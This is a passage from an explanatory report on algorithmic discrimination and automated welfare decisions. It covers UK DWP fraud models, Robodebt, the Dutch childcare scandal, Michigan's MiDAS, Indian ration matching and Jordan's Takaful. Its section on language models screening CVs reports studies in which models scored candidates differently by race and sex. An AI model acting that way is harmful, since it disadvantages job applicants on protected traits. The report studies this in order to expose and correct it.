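The result for non-UK nationals is a real-life version of the COMPAS dispute. The model's precision was almost the same for UK and non-UK nationals, so it was fair by that measure. But it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so it also wrongly referred them about 2.3 times as often and would have failed Amsterdam's test badly.

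The results for older claimants are poor whichever measure is used. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. The very high figure for the over-66s seems to reflect a lack of data, since they made up only 0.1% of the sample, and DWP itself advises caution about it. DWP judged the result for couples too favourably. It counted the result as good because both ratios were below 1, but the model referred couples nearly as often as single people even though the referrals were only a quarter as likely to be correct.

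DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and promised to retrain the model. It pointed out that the model found fraud about three times as effectively as a random sample, and that the legitimate claimants it flagged waited a median of one extra day. Staff are not told which cases the model selected, which is a sensible precaution against trusting it too much. These are fair points, but a median can hide much longer waits, and the benefit is also small. In a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's top official, Schofield (2025), put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests.

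The analysis covered only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions. DWP said nationality was not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, but section 9 of the Act defines race to include nationality. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

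Outsiders have learned little since. In August 2026, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK closed its inquiry after classified evidence satisfied it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). Even if nationality is not an input, the model may use proxies for it, and the published ratio of 2.27 still needs explaining. In October, a member of parliament asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave none, and stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". By November, the department was testing another model, this one to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

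### Language models that read job applications

Employers can now ask a generative model to read a CV and recommend whom to interview. Researchers test such models by sending them identical CVs under names that suggest different races and sexes, so any difference in the results must come from the name.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomised identities. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than comparable white men. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of getting a job by one to three percentage points.

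Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that bias in models' hiring decisions depends heavily on the prompt. With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers cut these gaps to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%, by suppressing the signals inside the models that corresponded to race and sex.

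The two experiments found opposite biases for Black men, so it is not safe to generalise that language models are biased against a particular group. An employer has to test its own model with its own prompt, and test again after changing either. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and neither study followed real applicants.

In a third experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they worked without AI or with neutral recommendations. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. Human review offers little protection if the reviewer follows biased recommendations.

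### How courts test indirect discrimination

US law calls indirect discrimination disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for its better jobs, because the rule excluded far more Black than white workers and the company had not shown that it related to the work. Congress wrote the test for disparate impact into employment law in 1991. An applicant must identify a specific practice and show that it disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Even then, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an effective alternative with less discriminatory results.

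For the first step, regulators use a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four fifths of another group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. If an employer interviews 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. The last step, looking for a less discriminatory alternative, is particularly important for software because developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently.

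In British and EU law, once claimants show that a rule puts their group at a particular disadvantage, whoever applies the rule must prove that it is proportionate. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to explain the difference. This helps people challenging an opaque model, who may be able to show a pattern in its results but not the cause. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, a benefit claimant can rely on the Equality Act or on the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights. If 60-year-olds challenged the advances model, DWP's legitimate aim and the short median delay would help its case, but it would have trouble explaining why it needs a model that is so often wrong about that age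 group.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on hiring software began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from the software firm Workday, and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. It held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an "agent" of employers that had delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). The ruling matters to every software vendor because applicants could sue the vendor directly instead of suing hundreds of employers one by one.

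In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the bar for this step is low. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, but the judge refused to dismiss the claim. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead.

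More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs now want to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability as well. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The case concerns three tools, which compare a CV with a job advert, measure how well an application fits, or find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that each customer decides whether to switch the tools on, and that there is no evidence the tools scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed tool as from nearly 500 that did not.

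That last comparison is a serious problem for the plaintiffs if it holds up. But an applicant who hears nothing cannot know whether software or a recruiter rejected her, so her account was always unlikely to show which one did. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

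### The US federal retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, backed Mobley early in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. The commission moved to close its pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

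Supporters of the order argue that the doctrine pushes employers to break discrimination law, because an employer that fears a lawsuit over statistics has a reason to adjust its results by race. They also argue that group differences can have many causes other than the employer's conduct. Defenders of the doctrine reply that the law has only ever banned differences that an employer cannot justify. They add that software makes intent an even less useful test, as in the case of the health-care company, where nobody meant to disadvantage Black patients.

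The supporters' objection has some force in Amsterdam's case, because the city weighted people's records by nationality to get the result it wanted. The objection is much weaker against other repairs. Training a model to predict illness instead of cost, or removing an input that adds nothing, improves the model without treating anyone differently because of race. Employers are more likely to look for such repairs if they may have to justify their results in court.

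Trump's order did not repeal the 1991 law, so people like Mobley can still sue. But they have lost the help of an agency that can investigate and demand an employer's records, which applicants usually lack in cases about software.

### Are human decision-makers any fairer?

Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant the Pulitzer Center quotes on the Amsterdam case, asks, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Caseworkers there were biased too, and nobody had tried to correct them systematically. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, similarly complains that returning to caseworkers was itself a decision in favour of a biased process.

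A model's results need to be compared with those of the people it would replace. A model is also easier to test, because an auditor can run it on thousands of altered files overnight, while caseworkers may behave differently when they know someone is watching. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model.

The claim that models can be corrected is less certain. Researchers found a specific mistake in the health-care algorithm and a better label to correct it, but Amsterdam's correction worked in testing and then failed on live applicants. Correcting a model also depends on someone collecting the data, and DWP could test for only one protected trait. A prejudiced recruiter affects applicants to one firm, whereas a fault in a widely used tool could affect the same applicant at many employers. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

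The comparison with humans therefore supports using a model if it has done better than staff on live cases for the groups most at risk, and if someone is ready to switch it off. Smart Check did not meet that standard. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asks why the city does not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but people it wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

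## How automated debts and benefit cuts leave people to prove their innocence

With the fraud scores described so far, an official still had to find something wrong before anyone owed money. Agencies in Australia and Michigan removed that step. Their software compared two sets of records, treated a mismatch as a debt or an offence, and sent a notice. The agencies then began recovering the money unless the person disproved the claim.

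Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Here, not replying counted against the person, although people can have many innocent reasons for not replying. The letter may have gone to an old address, the employer may have closed, or the recipient may not understand what the sum is for.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Its software applied a fixed rule and did not use machine learning.

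Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The system spread this total evenly across the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time.

Suppose a café worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the financial year, and the software divides that by 26 to get A$500 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real test), the result is a false debt of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in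 total. The scheme's 10% penalty brings this to A$2,860.

Income averaging is reliable only for people whose pay is steady throughout the period, and people often claim benefits because their pay is not. Students are badly affected because the academic and tax years don't coincide, as an expert witness pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The software could also count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

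### Answering a letter about work done five years ago

Australia had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Staff picked the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest and most suspicious discrepancies, contacted the recipient, and if necessary required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Under Robodebt, the employer's total became sufficient evidence of a debt, and the recipient had to find the evidence against it, according to the overview of a later Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). After the full online launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as staff had previously reviewed in a year.

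The notices concerned work done up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told staff to send callers back to the website. The debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the sum.

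People who replied promptly and honestly could still end up with a debt. The first letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and total pay. Many did because the total was correct, but nobody warned them that the system would then spread that pay over fortnights when they had not worked.

The department could have predicted most of this, because only about 40% of people made contact in its 2015 pilots. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

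According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by docking later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. People borrowed or went without food to pay. The judgment refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the latest settlement covers relatives who became mentally ill after such a death.

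### Why Robodebt lasted four years

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change, which the Royal Commission found to be false.

Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department did not appeal against these rulings. It corrected each successful appellant's debt and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so later appellants could not learn from them. In 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department responsible for benefits policy never had the advice finalised. The government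 stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By then the government had refunded the money it had collected, and cancelled the remaining averaged debts. A first class action settlement had added about A$112 million.

Documents that the Commission uncovered led to a second settlement, based on the allegation that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. It includes A$475 million in compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the case. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand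 caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury.

The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered and that those who missed the deadline get nothing from this second fund. Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027 and individual payments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package, most of it Robodebt, was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

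### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The law and the tax authority's own practices caused most of the harm in the Dutch scandal. A racist algorithm also played a part, and news coverage often focuses on it.

The Dutch state pays working parents up to 96% of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as partly self-learning. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A high score suspended the family's payments, and a civil servant then asked for more evidence. Parents who asked which document was missing or wrong often got no answer.

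The next step did not depend on the model. If a signature was missing, or a parent had paid her own share late or not in full, the authority reclaimed the whole benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the state pays €9,000, and the parents pay €800 of the €1,000 they owe. A proportionate rule would recover a few hundred euros at most, but under the "all or nothing" approach the parents had to repay all €9,000.

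A second rule made such debts harder to repay. If the authority had labelled someone a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, it assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the person pay in instalments. Poorer families were the most likely to owe more than €3,000 because they received the largest benefits.

Officials also put many parents under suspicion without using a risk score. They investigated whole groups, knowing that this would catch law-abiding parents. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the tax office had admitted singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because of their dual nationality.

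The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of parliament's first inquiry, blamed a law with no exception for hardship, officials who treated administrative errors as fraud, and administrative courts that upheld the harsh reading of the law until October 2019. That inquiry was not asked to look at risk profiles. The second inquiry did examine the use of data, and its report, the House's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law", 2024), found violations of privacy and equal treatment. It concluded that unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse, but placed them alongside failures by all three branches of government.

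The model therefore helped determine who came under scrutiny, but how much a parent could lose depended on the law and the officials. Under a proportionate law, a wrongly flagged parent would have lost only some weeks of payments, though that is still harmful. If the law had stayed the same but checks had been random, a parent who had underpaid by €200 could still have lost €9,000, but foreign nationals would not have faced that risk more often than others.

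By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to its answers in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The parents received about €40,400 each on average. The tests for compensation concern how officials treated a parent, such as whether they stopped her benefit without looking at her case, so the number of recognised victims doesn't measure how many people the algorithm harmed.

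The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026). In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary responsible rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about parents who lost their benefit for not answering letters. The state secretary wrote that the surviving records show that a standard letter was sent, but not whether or how the parent replied. She is right that such records cannot settle an individual case. But she has also refused to reassess the parents, so nobody is likely to establish the true figure.

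### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency automated the accusation of fraud itself. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which applied fixed rules to claims. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could spread earnings evenly over a period, in this case the weeks of a quarter. Someone who had worked one month and claimed benefits the next could therefore appear to have hidden wages.

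MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. It often sent this to an online account that the claimant had stopped checking after finding work. Anyone who didn't answer within about ten days could receive a fraud finding even though no human had seen the case. Fraud requires intent, which neither a wage record nor an unanswered message can show. Michigan's penalties were among the harshest in the country, at up to four times the disputed benefit plus interest. The agency could take them from wages and tax refunds.

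The agency ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. Of 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered about 22,000 cases. Both error rates are very high for a system that imposed penalties. In 2022, after years of litigation, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement with people whose money it had taken.

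### Arkansas's cuts to home care

Arkansas used software to reduce care rather than to claim money. The state pays for aides who help disabled people get out of bed, wash and eat at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to recommend how many hours of help to provide. After that the nurse entered answers to a long questionnaire, and software used about 60 of them to put the person into a category with a set number of hours. Researchers had derived the software's fixed rules from statistics on how much care different kinds of patient use.

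Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her could not tell her why. Colin Lecher, who investigated the programme for The Verge in 2018, described another assessor who recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated, and the questionnaire had no place to correct this.

The reasons emerged only when Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and its lawyers could question the people behind the system. The software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, affecting the care hours of hundreds of people. Dobbs would have had to find a coding error in software she could not see, whereas a person with a debt notice can at least look for a payslip. A federal judge found the state's notices inadequate in 2016, and a state judge struck the system down in 2018 because the public had not had a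 proper chance to comment on it.

The state had a reasonable motive, since nurses' judgements varied and two people with similar needs could get different hours of care. But nurses had been able to go back and correct a mistake, and under the new system they had no authority to do so.

### Does human review catch the mistakes?

Governments usually respond to such cases by promising that a person will check what the software proposes. Michigan's figures suggest that this helps, but not nearly enough. Staff took some part in another 22,589 fraud findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not reliably measure the effect of staff involvement.

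One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored instruments in a flight simulation. Those without a computer aid noticed 97% of certain events, while those who had the same instruments and an aid that failed to mention these events noticed only 59%.

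More recent experiments give similar results for trained people. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a generative model. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered checking its answers. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who got sound advice.

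In a study the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory model as one built to be fair. This result agrees with the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues.

People do not automatically defer to computers. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants gave an algorithm's advice no more weight than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. Civil servants who took part shortly after the childcare scandal did not show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

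There is also good evidence of human review working in a real agency. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model scores calls to a child protection hotline, and staff decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had followed the model alone, its investigation rates for calls about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

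The hotline workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's history, and they had the power to disagree with it. Dutch officials who reviewed flagged applications also had power, but the rules encouraged them to use it against parents. Amnesty International notes that the tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to uphold weak accusations.

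Proper checks also take time. If checking a Robodebt file took four hours, including a call to the employer, reviewing 20,000 notices a week would have required over 2,100 full-time staff. A five-minute glance at each would have required about 45. An agency that automates to save money will be tempted to choose the five-minute review, and can still say that a human checked every case.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, is the best-known criticism of such promises. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Worse, in his view, the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff. Before an agency puts an algorithm into use, Green wants it to justify using one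 at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The Allegheny results are the kind of evidence he asks for, so they do not refute him, but they suggest that an agency could pass his test if it gave reviewers independent information, time and real authority.

### Were these failures of policy rather than software?

Defenders of automation can fairly say that the software did what people told it to do. Ministers wanted savings, officials sidestepped legal advice, and a clerk could have divided A$13,000 by 26 without the system. In 2015, before the online system existed, Australian staff already raised debts by hand from the employer's total when people did not reply. In the Netherlands, courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach for years. Replacing the software would not have changed these policies.

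The objection is right about where the bad rules came from, but automation explains how they reached so many people so quickly. Robodebt's predicted savings depended on taking staff out of the process. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in the calculation and notification of debts during the online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Under the older procedure, a compliance officer would have phoned the café worker, heard that she lost her job in December, and closed the file. The law was no more lenient then, but staff had to look at the evidence before raising a debt, and there were only enough of them to do this 20,000 times a year.

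Automation also made the reasons for decisions harder to find. People appealing against a Robodebt first had to work out how it had arisen, and the department's documents made that almost impossible. The nurse in Arkansas could not explain the hours, and in Michigan often no official had made the decision.

Mistakes made by a fixed rule are easier to correct once a government admits them. Because Robodebt applied the same calculation to everyone, Australia could identify the averaged debts and refund about 381,000 people without asking them to prove anything. Dutch officials have had to reconstruct what happened family by family. They initially turned away 14,805 parents whom they later recognised as victims, and they missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that judges set for their decisions.

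The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff generally not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it. This would let the café worker keep her money while she looks for her payslips. It would not help the roughly 60% of people in the 2015 pilots who never made contact. They are protected only if the agency has to prove the debt before it bills them.

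## How identity checks and data matching exclude people from food aid and pensions

Australia and the Netherlands paid people and later demanded the money back. Authorities can also stop food aid and pensions before paying them out, often without sending a letter that the recipient could contest.

Two kinds of check can stop people from receiving food aid or pensions. Authentication tests whether the person at the counter is the registered recipient, and data matching tests whether other records, such as a list of car owners, make a household ineligible. Neither check involves generative AI, and some of the systems below don't use machine learning either.

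### Where the two checks fail

India's ration system covers about 800 million people. Most of them prove who they are with Aadhaar, a national ID number linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and face. The ration shop's reader usually sends the fingerprint to a central database, which returns whether it matches. This check can fail when age or manual work has worn the print smooth, the shop has lost its connection, or nobody has linked the recipient's Aadhaar number to the ration card. According to *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (Joseph, 2026), an Indian parliamentary committee still listed poor networks and biometric failures among elderly people and manual labourers as recurring problems in July 2026.

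Face checks have similar faults. India now requires them for pregnant women, new mothers and children under six to receive food rations. The children are checked through a parent, usually the mother. Tyagi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reports cases in three states where the software failed to match a mother's face to her old photograph and her child lost the benefit.

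Data matching is difficult because agencies record names and addresses in different ways. A rule that requires identical spelling treats Lakshmi Devi and Laxmi Devi as two people, while a looser rule may merge two women who share a common name. The Pulitzer Center reported that a matching system in the state of Haryana listed several thousand living people as dead, and the government stopped their old-age and widows' pensions. They had to prove to officials that they were alive.

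### How small error rates add up

If a household collects food every month and 2% of identity checks fail, its chance of passing all 12 checks in a year is 0.98^12, or about 78.5%, assuming the failures are independent. About 21.5% of households would therefore be turned away at least once a year.

The same households tend to fail fingerprint checks repeatedly, because a fingerprint that is worn in March is still worn in April. In the extreme case, the same 2% of households fail every month and get no food aid all year, while the rest never have a problem. An official who sees only the monthly failure rate cannot distinguish this from failures spread randomly across all households.

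In data matching, the risk of a false match grows with each database checked. If software checks households against 30 databases, with a 0.1% chance of error in each, about 3% of households will have at least one false match. In a state with ten million ration cards, that is about 300,000 households.

### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on authentication comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Jharkhand, summarised in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022). From 2016, the state installed electronic readers in its ration shops. A lottery decided which of 132 administrative blocks got the readers first and which got them last. The researchers did more than 14,000 household surveys and matched the answers to ration records to compare what the state sent with what people received.

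Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce theft, because a dealer can scan a customer's finger and still give her too little grain. Households received about 20% less than they were entitled to, both in blocks with the checks and in blocks without them. The checks did lead to more wasted trips for recipients. Those who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, about 23% of recipients when the checks became compulsory, lost about 10% of their benefits.

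In July 2017 the state began using the readers' sales records to decide how much grain to send. If a dealer had 100 kg to distribute and recorded sales of 70 kg, the state assumed he still had 30 kg and sent only 70 kg the next month. This reduced theft. The value of the rice and wheat the state sent fell by 31% in the first month, and the researchers estimate that about 70% of the fall was grain that would otherwise have gone missing.

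The other 30% came out of the rations of legitimate recipients. For every 100 rupees' worth of grain the state had been sending, dealers lost about 22 rupees and households about 9. The share of households that got no rice or wheat rose by ten percentage points. Much of this was avoidable. The state had deducted from dealers' deliveries all the grain they should have saved over eight to ten months, but many had already sold it or let it spoil, so their shops ran out. After dealers and recipients complained, the state suspended the policy, then later brought it back and reconciled stocks every month or two.

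The state introduced this stage everywhere at once, so the evidence on its effects is weaker than for the fingerprint checks, though the researchers could compare rice and wheat with goods the policy did not cover. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), the journal version of the study, estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost benefits at some point during the reforms.

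Jean Drèze and three colleagues, who had surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand, called the fingerprint checks "pain without gain". In a reply on the website Ideas for India, they argued that the checks addressed a problem that had not been serious, and that widows, elderly people and manual workers suffered most. The experiment supports them on the fingerprint checks alone. The later fall in theft is harder to dismiss, because fingerprints probably made it harder for dealers to invent sales. But the researchers who ran the experiment think the state could have achieved part of that reduction without the extra exclusion by starting every dealer with a clean slate.

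### Telangana's matching system

The government of Telangana, a state in southern India, uses software called Samagra Vedika to help decide who may have a ration card. The software combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Police in Hyderabad, the state capital, first used it to profile people of interest, and the state began using it for food rations in 2016.

Samagra Vedika uses machine learning to work out which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes the general technique, in which software sets aside pairs of records that obviously differ, scores the remaining pairs on how similar their names, addresses and other details are, and groups the records that seem to describe one person. Amnesty tried to audit Samagra Vedika itself but could not get access. The state refused to give journalists the code because the company that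 made it had "rights over" it.

Under the fixed eligibility rules, a family cannot have a card if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, if a member has a regular job, or if its income is above 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city (about $1,800 and $2,400). Samagra Vedika flags a family as ineligible when it finds a close enough match to a record that would disqualify the family under these rules.

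Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her card for subsidised food in 2016. Officials took four years to consider her new application and rejected it in 2021 because the software had linked her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, to a car owned by another man, Syed Hyder Ali. With a charity's help, she traced the real owner. Officials accepted the mistake but then told her, wrongly, that her income was too high. When Al Jazeera published its investigation in January 2024, she had been without subsidised food for more than seven years (*How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana*, Pulitzer Center, 2024).

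Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, so it was easier to accept a wrong match than to correct it. Nobody visited Bee's home, where 13 people lived in three rooms.

Telangana cancelled 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. This total does not measure the software's errors, because it starts two years before the state introduced Samagra Vedika and many of the families were no doubt ineligible. Better evidence came from the field checks of cancelled cards that India's Supreme Court ordered in April 2022. The state had cancelled the cards "without giving any opportunity of hearing" to the holders (Supreme Court of India, 2022). About 492,000 households applied for a new check. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

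Al Jazeera treats 7.5% as a minimum for wrongful cancellations. The rate among all cancelled cards could be higher, because officials who had earlier accepted the software's results may well have rejected valid claims again. But it could also be lower, because families who knew they were eligible were more likely to apply. The state has said that it links a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. Even if only 5% of the cancellations were wrong, 93,000 families would have lost their food rations.

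In January 2024 Telangana was using the same technology to assess new ration card applications, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). A new government began issuing more than 561,000 cards in July 2025, and a year later there were 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people. The state required cardholders to confirm their identities by 31 July 2026 (Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026)). Such deadlines can affect many people. In Punjab, about 2.1 million of 15.2 million ration recipients had not completed the same check, according to figures from India's Department of Food and Public Distribution.

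### Ranking the poor in Jordan

Jordan's cash programme, Takaful, can exclude a poor family even when every record about that family is correct. The programme began in 2019 with World Bank support and pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month. According to a 2023 Human Rights Watch report, it screens out families that fail the basic conditions, then uses an algorithm to rank the rest by how poor they seem. The money goes to the families ranked poorest.

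The ranking depends on 57 indicators. They include water consumption and the age of the family's car (Middle East Eye's *Jordan*), as well as household size and whether the family owns livestock or a business (Toh and Braunschweiger (2023), in *Jordan*). The indicators may separate rich from poor reasonably well on average, but they can be badly wrong about an individual household. A family of eight with a leaking tank uses a lot of water. A man who sells vegetables from an old van owns a vehicle and a business, but may still be unable to feed his children. AP (2023) cites owners of modest businesses as an example of needy people the programme leaves out.

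An appeal is of limited use in such a case because there is no false record to correct. Human Rights Watch notes that the World Bank has acknowledged problems with this kind of targeting and has responded by financing technology meant to make it more accurate. Better data would not help the vegetable seller unless the formula also changed. The programme was still paying families in February 2024, when CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University, listed similar programmes in places including Morocco, Iraq, Egypt and Lebanon.

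### Serbia's Social Card register

Serbia's Social Card register combines data about benefit recipients in one database. It has operated since March 2022, and the government says it makes benefits fairer and prevents fraud. According to Amnesty, neither the Serbian nor the Jordanian system had the machine-learning layer used in Telangana.

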